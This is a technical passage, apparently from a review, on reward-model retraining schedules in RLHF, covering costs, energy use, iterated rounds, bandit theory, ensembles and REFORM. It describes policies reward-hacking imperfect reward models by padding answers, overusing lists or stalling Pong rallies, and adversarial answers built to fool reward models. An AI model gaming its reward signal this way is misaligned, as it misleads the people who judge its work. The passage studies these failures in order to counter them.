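Labelling 10,000 pairs at $1.30 each costs $13,000. The computing for an Instruct update would also cost $13,000, at the $2 per H100-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use. For Think, the computing would cost about $193,000, so the labels would be only about 6% of the total. If a rule change affects 500 old pairs, as in the earlier example about medicine doses, relabelling them would cost about $650.

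Training the reward model can be far cheaper than labelling its data. In *Balancing the Budget*, training a small set of added weights in an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour, or $0.000175 per example. The appendix gives $0.00001, which does not follow from its own figures. Labels for the same examples would cost $5,000–10,000. The examples were short mathematics problems and the method was supervised fine-tuning, so preference pairs with long answers would take more computing, but labelling would still cost far more than training.

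Labelling uses little electricity. If labelling a pair takes two minutes on average, 10,000 pairs take about 333 hours, and a computer drawing 50 watts would use about 17 kWh in that time.

The delay from labelling is more serious. Lambert says a typical labelling contract takes about six weeks to deliver its data. Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about nine days, including several runs of each stage to compare settings.

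A small batch of labels may not be enough to improve a model. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on different amounts of human preference data and used an AI judge to compare their answers with reference answers. On a summarisation task, Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons before this training. After training on 230 human-labelled pairs, it won 20%, and it needed about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800 of labels, to recover. Each run started from the base model and used only the new pairs. A developer updating a reward model can keep the old labels that are still valid, so a small batch should be less risky.

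The same researchers produced AI-labelled pairs for one to two cents each, including the cost of writing the answers. At two cents each, 10,000 pairs would cost $200.

### Comparison with pretraining and daily use

Training the shared 32-billion-parameter base model used 1,514,671 kWh, mostly for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from trillions of words of text. An Instruct update uses 0.3% of that energy, so monthly updates would take 26 years to use as much as training the base model did. A Think update uses 6.5%, so monthly updates would take a little over 15 months.

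Moving from monthly to quarterly updates avoids eight updates a year. For Instruct, that saves about 38,000 kWh, or 2.5% of the energy used for the base model. For Think, it saves about 788,000 kWh, or 52%. These figures assume that each update repeats all of the original policy training. If each update were instead a shorter run from the existing policy, skipping it would save less.

Daily use is harder to compare because few companies publish how much energy their services use. Epoch AI estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses less energy than a microwave oven running for ten seconds, which is about 2.8 watt-hours for a 1,000-watt oven. An Instruct update therefore uses at least as much energy as 1.7 million such prompts.

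Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the service. With 10 million messages a day, users would send that many in about four hours. Even if each message used only a tenth of the upper limit, matching the energy of one update would take less than two days, so monthly updates would be a small part of the total. With 10,000 messages a day, it would take nearly six months at the upper limit, and longer if each message used less. A small service that trains its own model could use more electricity on frequent updates than on answering its users. These estimates do not apply to Think, because a reasoning model also uses more energy for each answer.

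### Why energy, carbon and money can favour different schedules

Carbon emissions can depend more on the local electricity supply than on the amount of energy used. The review by Bahi and colleagues lists published estimates of 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training GPT-3, and 433 MWh and 24.7 tonnes for BLOOM, another language model of about the same size. By these estimates, GPT-3 used about three times as much energy but caused about 22 times the emissions.

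Olmo 3's data centre in Texas emitted 0.332 kg per kWh, while the BLOOM figures imply about 0.057 kg. Four Instruct updates a year in Texas would use about 19,000 kWh and emit 6.4 tonnes. Twelve updates a year on BLOOM's cleaner grid would use three times the energy but emit only 3.3 tonnes. A developer concerned mainly about carbon might therefore cut emissions more by moving the training to a cleaner grid than by postponing updates.

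Rental cost depends more on GPU-hours than on energy use. In Instruct's reinforcement learning, generating rollouts and updating the weights each took 2,853 GPU-hours, so each would cost about $5,700 in rent. Generation used 4.7 times as much energy, because the machines that update the weights were often idle. Reserving the updating machines for half as long would save about $2,850 but at most 384 kWh. Generating a quarter fewer rollouts would save about $1,430 in rent for the generating machines and 894 kWh.

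The choice of labels can also make a more frequent update schedule cheaper even though it uses more energy. Suppose each update needs 10,000 new pairs. Four Instruct updates a year with human labels would cost about $104,000 and use 19,000 kWh. Six updates with AI labels at two cents each would cost $79,000 and use at least 29,000 kWh. This comparison assumes the AI labels are good enough to replace human ones.

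## How many updates are needed

A slower schedule saves energy mainly by skipping full updates, so a developer needs to know how many can be skipped without harming the policy. The evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own schedules, a four-round simulation, and mathematical work on learners that seldom change their behaviour. None of the developers discussed here compared weekly updates with monthly ones on the same system.

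### Continuous retraining, 2017–2019

At first, researchers retrained reward models almost continuously. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare clips one or two seconds long. While the agent practised, people compared its recent clips and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. Constant updating was affordable because an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage.

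To test whether the later comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with simulated labels, using only comparisons from the beginning of the run. The agents did poorly. In Pong, the reward model had learned from the early clips only part of what the game rewards, so some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

The full method also collected fewer labels per step as training went on, with the rate roughly halving when an agent's total training steps doubled.

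*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* brought this approach to text. The team trained its reward model once at the start and 19 more times during policy training, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far. It scheduled retraining by the number of labels collected and gathered labels faster early on, so about half of the 19 retrainings took place in the first 29% of the run.

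The benefit of continuous updates depended on the task. With 60,000 labels for each approach, judges preferred the continuously updated policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). For continuing stories in a cheerful or descriptive style, the two approaches were about equal. Even the summary results are uncertain, because training runs varied a lot. On Reddit, the policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 for only 40% of posts.

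The team nevertheless decided to use batches in future. A bug in labelling, reward model training or policy training could stop the whole run, and it was hard to work on one part at a time. The labelling company often identified a careless labeller only after the reward model had learned from that person's labels. With batches, the team could check the labels, train the reward model, and then keep it fixed while the policy trained.

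### Weekly schedules, 2022–2023

By 2022, Anthropic was retraining its reward models and policies about once a week. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that their reward models became unreliable at high scores, probably because few training answers scored that highly. A policy trained to earn high scores could supply more such answers. Each week, crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies, and the team trained new models on the old and new comparisons together. The team showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied.

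The new answers were harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the initial models, 70% of pairs chosen with the help of an early reward model, and 67% of pairs from the weekly policies. A team that tests each reward model on the newest pairs may therefore see accuracy fall even when the reward model is improving.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the weekly policies to ones trained on the original data, but the weekly policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial models' answers. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly among answers from the initial models, answers chosen with a reward model, and answers from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers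 clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

This is good evidence that labels on newer answers are more useful than the same number of labels on old ones. It does not support a weekly schedule, because a mixture gathered over a few slower rounds might have worked as well.

Meta also collected labels weekly for its Llama 2 chat models because, according to *Llama 2* (2023), policy shift can quickly reduce a reward model's accuracy. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, counts 14 batches of labels, with more than 1.4 million comparisons in total, or about 100,000 per batch. Meta describes only five successive versions of the policy, about one for every three batches. Policy training, which uses most of the energy, was therefore less frequent than labelling.

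The Llama 2 team also found that a new round can undo earlier progress. Version 3 learned only from answers that version 2 had written, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures. Reward model accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended, so further updates might still have helped after the fifth version.

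### Llama 3 and later recipes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. The team trained each reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO. Answers from a much older policy contain less information about the current policy's mistakes.

The later rounds also covered harder tasks. For tool use, such as running a web search or a piece of code, labellers first judged single exchanges, then longer conversations, and then multi-step tasks. Some of the six rounds may therefore have been needed to add skills, and a developer who only wants to keep an existing assistant up to date might need fewer.

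Training methods have changed considerably since then. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model. In 2026, several developers began training separate specialist models for different subjects and then training one final model to reproduce the specialists' abilities. If a developer using this method changes the reward model for one subject, it may need to retrain only that subject's specialist, but it must then train the final model again.

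Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, grows from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Repeating all of that work every week would cost far more than it did in 2022.

These accounts list the stages of training but don't report how often developers retrain a reward model. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods for collecting it. The weekly schedules and the six rounds are therefore evidence about systems from 2022 to 2024, and current practice may be quite different.

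### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF directly. The experiments used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for experiments with simulated feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human labellers.

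In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). They measured quality on 2,000 other prompts. They ran four rounds of each version of the procedure, repeating most versions eight times with different random seeds and one version four times. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus 18 hours for the gold model to score the results.

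The first round showed the usual overoptimisation, with the gold score falling sharply and becoming negative past a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at such distances, and the reward model's average score was much closer to the gold model's. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Average scores can hide disagreement about unusual answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores. In every round, the distributions became less similar when the policy moved far from its starting point. Even in the later rounds, the reward model was less reliable than the averages suggested.

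### What to keep from earlier rounds

After several rounds, a developer has several sets of labels, several reward models and several policies. The study compared ways of reusing each.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best, especially when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its starting point. The researchers also tried using only the latest labels, or a sample from all rounds that kept the total number of labels constant. Both did much better than a single round but not as well as pooling. Making sure the sample included every prompt once made little difference.

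Pooling gave the fourth reward model four times as many labels as the first, so part of its advantage came from the amount of data. A single large batch at the start might have provided some of the same benefit, but the study didn't test this. The reward models that used only the latest labels had no extra data and still improved on the first round, so labels on the current policy's answers help even when the total stays the same.

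Pooling takes more compute with each round. If every round adds 1,000 pairs, four rounds of reward model training process 10,000 pairs in total, compared with 4,000 for a fixed-size sample. Over twelve rounds, the totals are 78,000 and 12,000.

We can estimate when this would matter from the Olmo 3 figures. Suppose training a reward model on one round's labels takes 441 kWh, as the Instruct model's DPO stage did. The tenth reward model, trained on the pooled labels from all ten rounds, would then take 4,410 kWh, slightly more than the 4,343 kWh for Instruct's policy training. For the Think model, the tenth reward model would take only about 5% as much energy as policy training. A developer might therefore start sampling its old labels after several rounds if its policy training uses little energy, but could keep pooling them for much longer if it uses a lot.

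Combining the reward models took less compute. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the weights of all the models so far, averaging their scores, and using the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest model alone, and none matched pooling. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require every reward model to score each rollout, which shifts some of the computation to policy training, whereas averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

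The most reliable method was to start every round from the supervised fine-tuned model. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had also made its answers less varied, so the next round had a narrower range of answers to learn from.

A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. This produced steady improvement, particularly with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

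Continuing from the existing policy can save energy because it can take less training than starting again, but these results suggest that a better reward model may not repair the damage done by an earlier one. A developer who wants to continue should therefore stop each round before true quality falls. Otherwise, the developer may have to repeat all of policy training at the next update.

### Why three rounds is not a general law

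The evidence for a slowdown after three rounds comes from only one further round, because the study ended after four. When the slowdown occurs also depends on the number of prompts in each round. With 10,000 prompts per round instead of 1,000, the reward model might have reached the same accuracy in fewer rounds, while with 100 it would probably have needed many more.

The number of updates needed also depends on how far the policy moves. These policies trained for 6,000 steps under a very weak penalty and could move hundreds of nats. With a tighter limit, each reward model might last longer. The slowdown could also be due to the small size of the reward models, which may have had little capacity to learn from further labels.

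Most importantly, the gold model never changed. Once a reward model nearly matches a fixed standard, further updates bring little benefit. But if people's wishes or the developer's rules then change, the reward model needs another update, however many it has already had.

Repeated updates are also not guaranteed to settle. Wolf and colleagues relate the process to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later predict. A new reward model changes the policy, and the new policy produces different answers for the reward model to score. The process has settled when retraining on those answers would produce the same reward model.

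Theory guarantees quick progress towards that point only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers. The KL-penalised objective can violate this condition when the penalty is weak. At its exact optimum with a $\beta$ of 0.0001, raising one answer's score by 0.001 would make that answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others. Training for a limited number of steps would change the policy less than this, but a small reward model update can still change it a great deal.

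### Learning in a few large batches

Theory can also show how few updates are enough when preferences stay the same. The usual starting point is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. In a batched bandit problem, the learner can use its results only at the end of each batch, much as a policy can't benefit from new labels until its next update.

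RLHF research uses a similar setup. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes infrequent policy updates because updating a language model takes a lot of resources. Two policies generate answers to a large batch of prompts, and neither is updated until the whole batch has been labeled. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this batching as a general version of Anthropic's and Meta's schedules. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives a practical procedure that adds each round's preference pairs to those from all earlier rounds.

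For ordinary bandits, a few batches can be enough. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) shows that for $T$ decisions between two options, on the order of $\log\log T$ batches can keep regret close to the best possible.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that after $n$ results, the learner still loses up to $1/\sqrt{n}$ on each decision, and that it loses up to 1 per decision before it has any results. With 65,536 decisions, it could use these five batches:

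| Batch | Last decision | Earlier results | Maximum loss per decision | Maximum loss in batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0 | 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 256 | 1/16 | 240 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 1/64 | 192 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 1/128 | 128 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 32,768 | about 1/181 | 181 |

With four updates, the total loss is at most 997, less than twice the loss of up to about 512 for a learner that updated after every decision. Squaring the number of decisions, to about 4.3 billion, would add only one batch.

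The timing of updates is as important as their number. With five equal batches, the learner would make about 13,100 decisions before its first update and could lose 13,100 in that batch alone. The best schedule starts with short batches and lengthens them as the learner gains knowledge. The 2017 and 2019 experiments also collected labels fastest at the beginning. A fixed weekly or monthly schedule does not follow this pattern.

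The comparison between bandits and RLHF is loose. Regret counts every poor choice made while learning, but a developer may not mind if labellers see some bad answers before release. A bandit algorithm also accounts for its uncertainty when choosing, while an RLHF policy trains for thousands of steps towards whatever the reward model overrates.

### The determinant rule

A schedule set in advance can't adjust to how much new information the labels provide. A few comparisons of a new kind may improve the reward model more than a thousand that resemble its existing training data. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives a rule that updates the learner only when it has gained enough information.

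The rule assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as an answer's length and its accuracy. To apply it to preference pairs, let the vector $x_i$ hold the differences between the two answers' features in pair $i$. The information matrix is

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that sets the starting value. The determinant of $V$ measures how tightly the data pin down the weights, taking all directions together. The learner updates when

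$$\det V_{\text{now}} \geq c \, \det V_{\text{last update}}$$

for some chosen factor $c$ greater than 1.

Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and that at the last update

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The reward model has learned a lot about length and little about accuracy. The determinant is $100 \times 4 = 400$, so with $c = 2$ the next update comes when it reaches 800. That takes 100 new pairs if each differs only in length, by one unit ($200 \times 4 = 800$), but only four if each differs only in accuracy, also by one unit ($100 \times 8 = 800$).

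The rule also limits the total number of updates. If $\lambda$ is 1 and no feature difference has a length greater than 1, the number of updates over $T$ labelled pairs with $d$ features is at most

$$\frac{d \,\log(1+T/d)}{\log c}$$

With two features, 10,000 pairs and $c = 2$, the limit is 24 updates. Raising $c$ to 10 reduces the limit to 7, but the upper bound on regret grows with $\sqrt{c}$, so it would be a little over twice as high.

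The limit is much less useful for large reward models. With 1,000 features, 10,000 pairs and $c = 2$, the limit is 3,459 updates. Real reward models have millions or billions of weights, and the features they use can change during training. A developer could apply the rule to a small set of fixed features and use it to spot informative labels, but the theoretical guarantee would no longer hold.

### How preference drift changes the answer

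Both results assume that preferences stay the same. If they change, the determinant rule can become dangerously slow. Every label adds to the information matrix, even one that has since become wrong, so the learner appears more certain as its data grow older.

With two features and an even mix of pairs, the total number of labels must grow by about 41% each time to double the determinant. After 10,000 labels, the next update would come about 4,100 labels later. At 1,000 labels a week, that is a wait of about four weeks, and the next two waits would be about six and eight weeks. The waits would keep growing even if people's wishes were changing at a steady rate.

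*Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) studies a learner that deals with drift by discarding its old results at regular intervals and starting again. The paper measures drift by $V_T$, the largest change in any option's average reward at each step, summed over $T$ decisions. Shorter intervals leave the learner with less out-of-date information but make it spend more time learning from scratch.

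The best interval balances these two costs. If the learner restarts every $\Delta$ decisions, learning costs about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per interval, or $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ in total, and out-of-date results cost about $\Delta V_T$. Ignoring constants and the number of options, the sum is smallest when

$$\Delta \approx \left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{2/3}$$

Over a million decisions with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, a learner should restart about every 10,000 decisions, or 100 times, if the total drift is 1. If the drift is 8, it should restart every 2,500 decisions, or 400 times. If the drift is only 0.001, the interval is a million decisions, so it doesn't need to restart. If preferences are stable, the learner could manage with about five batches.

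If preferences drift at a constant rate, doubling the number of decisions doubles the total drift but leaves the best interval between restarts unchanged, so the learner needs twice as many restarts. Updates can become rarer as a system matures if preferences are stable, but a developer facing steady drift can't expect that.

Restarting discards all old data, while pooling, which worked best on AlpacaFarm, keeps it. Every old label on AlpacaFarm stayed correct because the gold model never changed. Discarding everything can be worthwhile when the learner doesn't know when or how rewards will change, as Besbes, Gur and Zeevi assumed.

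When developers change a rule, they often know which pairs it affects, so they can relabel those pairs and pool them with the rest, as in the earlier example about medicine doses. Restart intervals are more useful for gradual changes in opinion, but the formula requires a rate of drift, which the kidney study could not provide.

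## Training a reward model to last longer

Developers can also update a reward model less often by training it to stay reliable for longer. A reward model's durability is how far the policy can move from its starting point before true quality stops rising. This is the peak distance $d^{*}$ on the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. A technique that improves the policy without moving the peak may be useful, but it doesn't postpone the next update. Developers apply durability techniques before or during policy training, and the reward model's weights stay fixed once that training begins.

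### Scoring with several reward models

In an ensemble, several reward models score every rollout, and a rule combines their scores into one reward. The developer trains each model on the same preference pairs with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The models score answers like those in the training data similarly but may make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

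Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. The policy can train on their mean, on the lowest score, or on the mean less a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i-\bar r\right)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from model $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three reward models score a padded summary and a concise one, and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

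| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Concise | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Model 1 overrates padding by enough to give the padded summary the higher mean score. The concise summary scores higher under both the minimum and the penalty. But if all three models gave the padded summary a 4, its score would be 4 under every rule.

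The scores must also share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not set. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others did, the minimum would always be that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with a small extra training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Results from 2023

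Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each, and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.

With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 answers (about 8.4 nats), ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models, or about 75% higher with the noisy labels. Gold scores never fell in that range when the researchers scored answers by the ensemble's minimum or with the disagreement penalty, but they did fall with the mean when labels were noisy.

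The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it until the researchers added a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). A single reward model needed a $\beta$ of 0.2 to remove it, and the policy improved much less. Combining an ensemble with a weak KL penalty therefore moved the peak beyond the end of the 3,000-step runs, by an unknown amount.

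These comparisons used scores at the end of a fixed amount of training. A run against a single reward model would have scored higher if the researchers had stopped it at its peak, so early stopping might have provided part of the ensemble's advantage. The reward models also never changed during the experiments. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when developers retrain regularly. Wolf and colleagues later had mixed results from combining the reward models of successive rounds.

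Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each language model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N sampling with the largest reward models beat the starting policy's answers in 85.3% of comparisons when using a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of models that shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble of models with different pretraining.

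In reinforcement learning, true quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with several reward models pretrained separately. This is some evidence that separate pretraining helps reward models last longer, but pretraining usually takes far more computing than an update, so few developers would repeat it for that reason alone.

### Errors that every member shares

Even ensemble members with different pretraining shared some faults. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of answers from a policy trained against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

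Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how shared errors limit the benefit of more models. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error in their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more can never reduce it below 50%. With a correlation of 0.9, five models reduce it only to 92%. Coste and colleagues likewise found little improvement from adding a fifth model to an ensemble of four.

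The same paper limits how much best-of-K sampling can overstate quality, which gives a rough estimate of durability. If errors are normally distributed, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $K$ is the number of candidates and $v$ is the variance of the combined error, excluding any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 can choose among about 100 candidates with the same limit as a single model choosing among 16. This increases the KL distance from 1.8 to 3.6 nats. At a correlation of 0.9, the five models could choose among only about 20 candidates, or 2.1 nats. The limit does not show where true quality peaks, but it suggests that five very similar reward models add little durability.

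Developers can't find errors that all the models share by studying the scores alone. If every model overrates lists by 1 point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, and conclude that detecting a shared error takes either an outside source of judgement, such as new human labels, or further assumptions about the errors.

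### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models has to keep all five in memory and run each one on every rollout. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into one reward model, which needs no more memory or compute than a single member of the ensemble.

The developer trains several reward models from the same pretrained model, each with a different data order and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. The runs can also start from different points in supervised fine-tuning. The developer then averages each weight across the reward models and trains the policy against the averaged model.

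Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that performs badly, but models with the same pretraining have weights close enough for averaging to work. In Ramé and colleagues' tests, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the originals were on average. For example, models with accuracies of 70% and 72% would produce one with at least 71%. Averaging also weakens the effect of wrong labels, because each training run memorises them differently.

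On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the policy's peak quality and delayed its decline, but didn't prevent it. This is direct evidence that averaging makes a reward model last longer.

Ramé and colleagues found that weight averaging depends on shared pretraining, so WARM can't combine reward models that were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining was the kind of variety that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*. With WARM, an error from pretraining would probably be present in every run and survive the averaging.

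Ensemble members can also save memory by sharing most of their weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles with one shared network and several scoring layers, and others that give each member a small set of added weights. It cites a comparison in which the added weights protected better against overoptimisation. *POETS* (2026) reports that an ensemble built on a shared network increased computation by only 7.7%, with little benefit from more than eight members. Its members were policies, so the 7.7% is only a guide to how much computation an ensemble of reward models would add. Members that share more of their weights are also likely to share more of their errors.

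### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning selects the pairs whose labels are likely to teach the reward model most. The Bradley-Terry formula shows which these are. Suppose a score depends on one feature with a weight of 1, and the two answers differ by $x$ in that feature. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first answer, the label's information about the weight is

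$$p(1-p)\,x^2$$

This is only 0.0025 at a difference of 0.1, because the answers are almost the same, and 0.09 at a difference of 6, because the labeller's choice is nearly certain in advance. It is highest, at 0.44, when the difference is about 2.4.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this measure, called Fisher information, to the final layer of a reward model. They recommend a varied set of pairs with moderate differences in score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead favours pairs with nearly equal scores. The two recommendations are compatible when an answer has several features. For example, two answers may have close scores because one is more accurate and the other is better written, but a label would still reveal a lot about how people weigh accuracy against style.

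This may not save many labels in practice. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble chose the pairs to label. It did no better than random selection, so it saved no labels, and its uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving attribute this to all the ensemble's members having the same pretraining.

The case for a saving is stronger with later methods. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses an ensemble to train a reward model that checks each step of a mathematical solution. It skips examples the ensemble is confident about and gets labels from a large reasoning model only for the rest. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) finds that picking the best answer to a prompt and picking the most informative pair are different problems, and recommends two selection methods for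 small labelling budgets. Its pipeline generates answers from many language models for each prompt, and this computation offsets part of any saving on labels.

If active learning did halve the number of labels needed, a developer who would otherwise need 10,000 pairs at $1.30 each would save $6,500. It would delay the next update only slightly, because under the rule that Aouad and colleagues propose, making each label worth two ordinary ones would extend the useful distance by only 0.7 nats.

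Choosing which pairs to label by ensemble disagreement can also miss errors that all the models share. If every model confidently overrates responses with lists, the models won't disagree about them, so those pairs won't be selected for labelling. Labelling some pairs at random would give the developer a chance to notice the error.

### REFORM

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a reward model to find its own mistakes before they surface in policy training. The method, REFORM, starts with an ordinary reward model and selects the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, since earlier work by Pathmanathan and others suggested that these pairs influence training most.

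For each selected pair, REFORM generates a new version of the preferred answer that should still be good but gets a low score from the reward model. At each step, it takes the five most likely next tokens from a policy trained on the preferences and picks one that lowers the score while keeping the text fairly natural. To generate bad answers with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed labels and picks tokens that raise the score.

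In one example, the prompt asked for help with a cyberattack. REFORM wrote a refusal with capital letters scattered through it. The reward model scored this refusal −1.21, compared with 2.08 for an answer that explained how to carry out the attack.

The method keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other answer in the original pair. It adds the corrected pairs to the training data and trains a new reward model from scratch. This increased Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The paper describes the addition as 5%, but it is 10%, which matches adding two new pairs for each one selected.

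Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test answers by adding padding, capitals, repetition or misspellings. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse with capitals. They also did better on average than a method that used about seven times as much data.

Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on a second safety dataset. Each test set has 512 pairs, so accuracy fell by about three pairs and nine pairs, few enough that chance could explain the drops.

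The researchers had to retrain the reward model from scratch. When they trained the existing model on only the new pairs, its accuracy on the second dataset dropped to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. REFORM is therefore a way to prepare a reward model before use, not a quick repair for one already in service. The search also requires extra compute, because the reward model must score five possible continuations for every token.

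Policies trained with REFORM were about as good as those trained with ordinary reward models, or slightly better. But Pathmanathan and Huang didn't measure how quality changed as the policy moved further away, so whether REFORM makes a reward model last longer remains untested. Resistance to misspellings would help only if the policy started to write misspelled answers.

### Moving the policy less

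Strengthening the KL penalty or stopping training earlier can also make a reward model last longer, because the policy never reaches the answers that the reward model would misjudge. Neither corrects the reward model's errors, and both give up some of the policy's improvement. *PIRA* (2025) says that such limits "often underexploit the model's full learning potential". Eisenstein and colleagues add that when developers are confident the new answers are better, they want the policy to move away from its starting point.

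The overoptimisation curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping at half the peak distance loses only 15% of the maximum gain, but stopping at a quarter of it loses 40%. Without a KL penalty, stopping halfway also saves about half the policy training. If a run like the one for Olmo 3's Instruct model reached its peak on the last step, stopping halfway would save about 2,170 kWh, more than four times the energy used to train the reward model. Early stopping is therefore attractive when the last 15% of the gain isn't essential.

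A better reward model can also raise the maximum gain on the curve, which is $b\,d^{*}$. In the earlier illustration, the 10% reduction in $b$ that moved the peak would also raise the maximum gain by about 26%. A KL limit can't raise it, because it only keeps the policy somewhere on the existing curve.

### When the extra training saves energy

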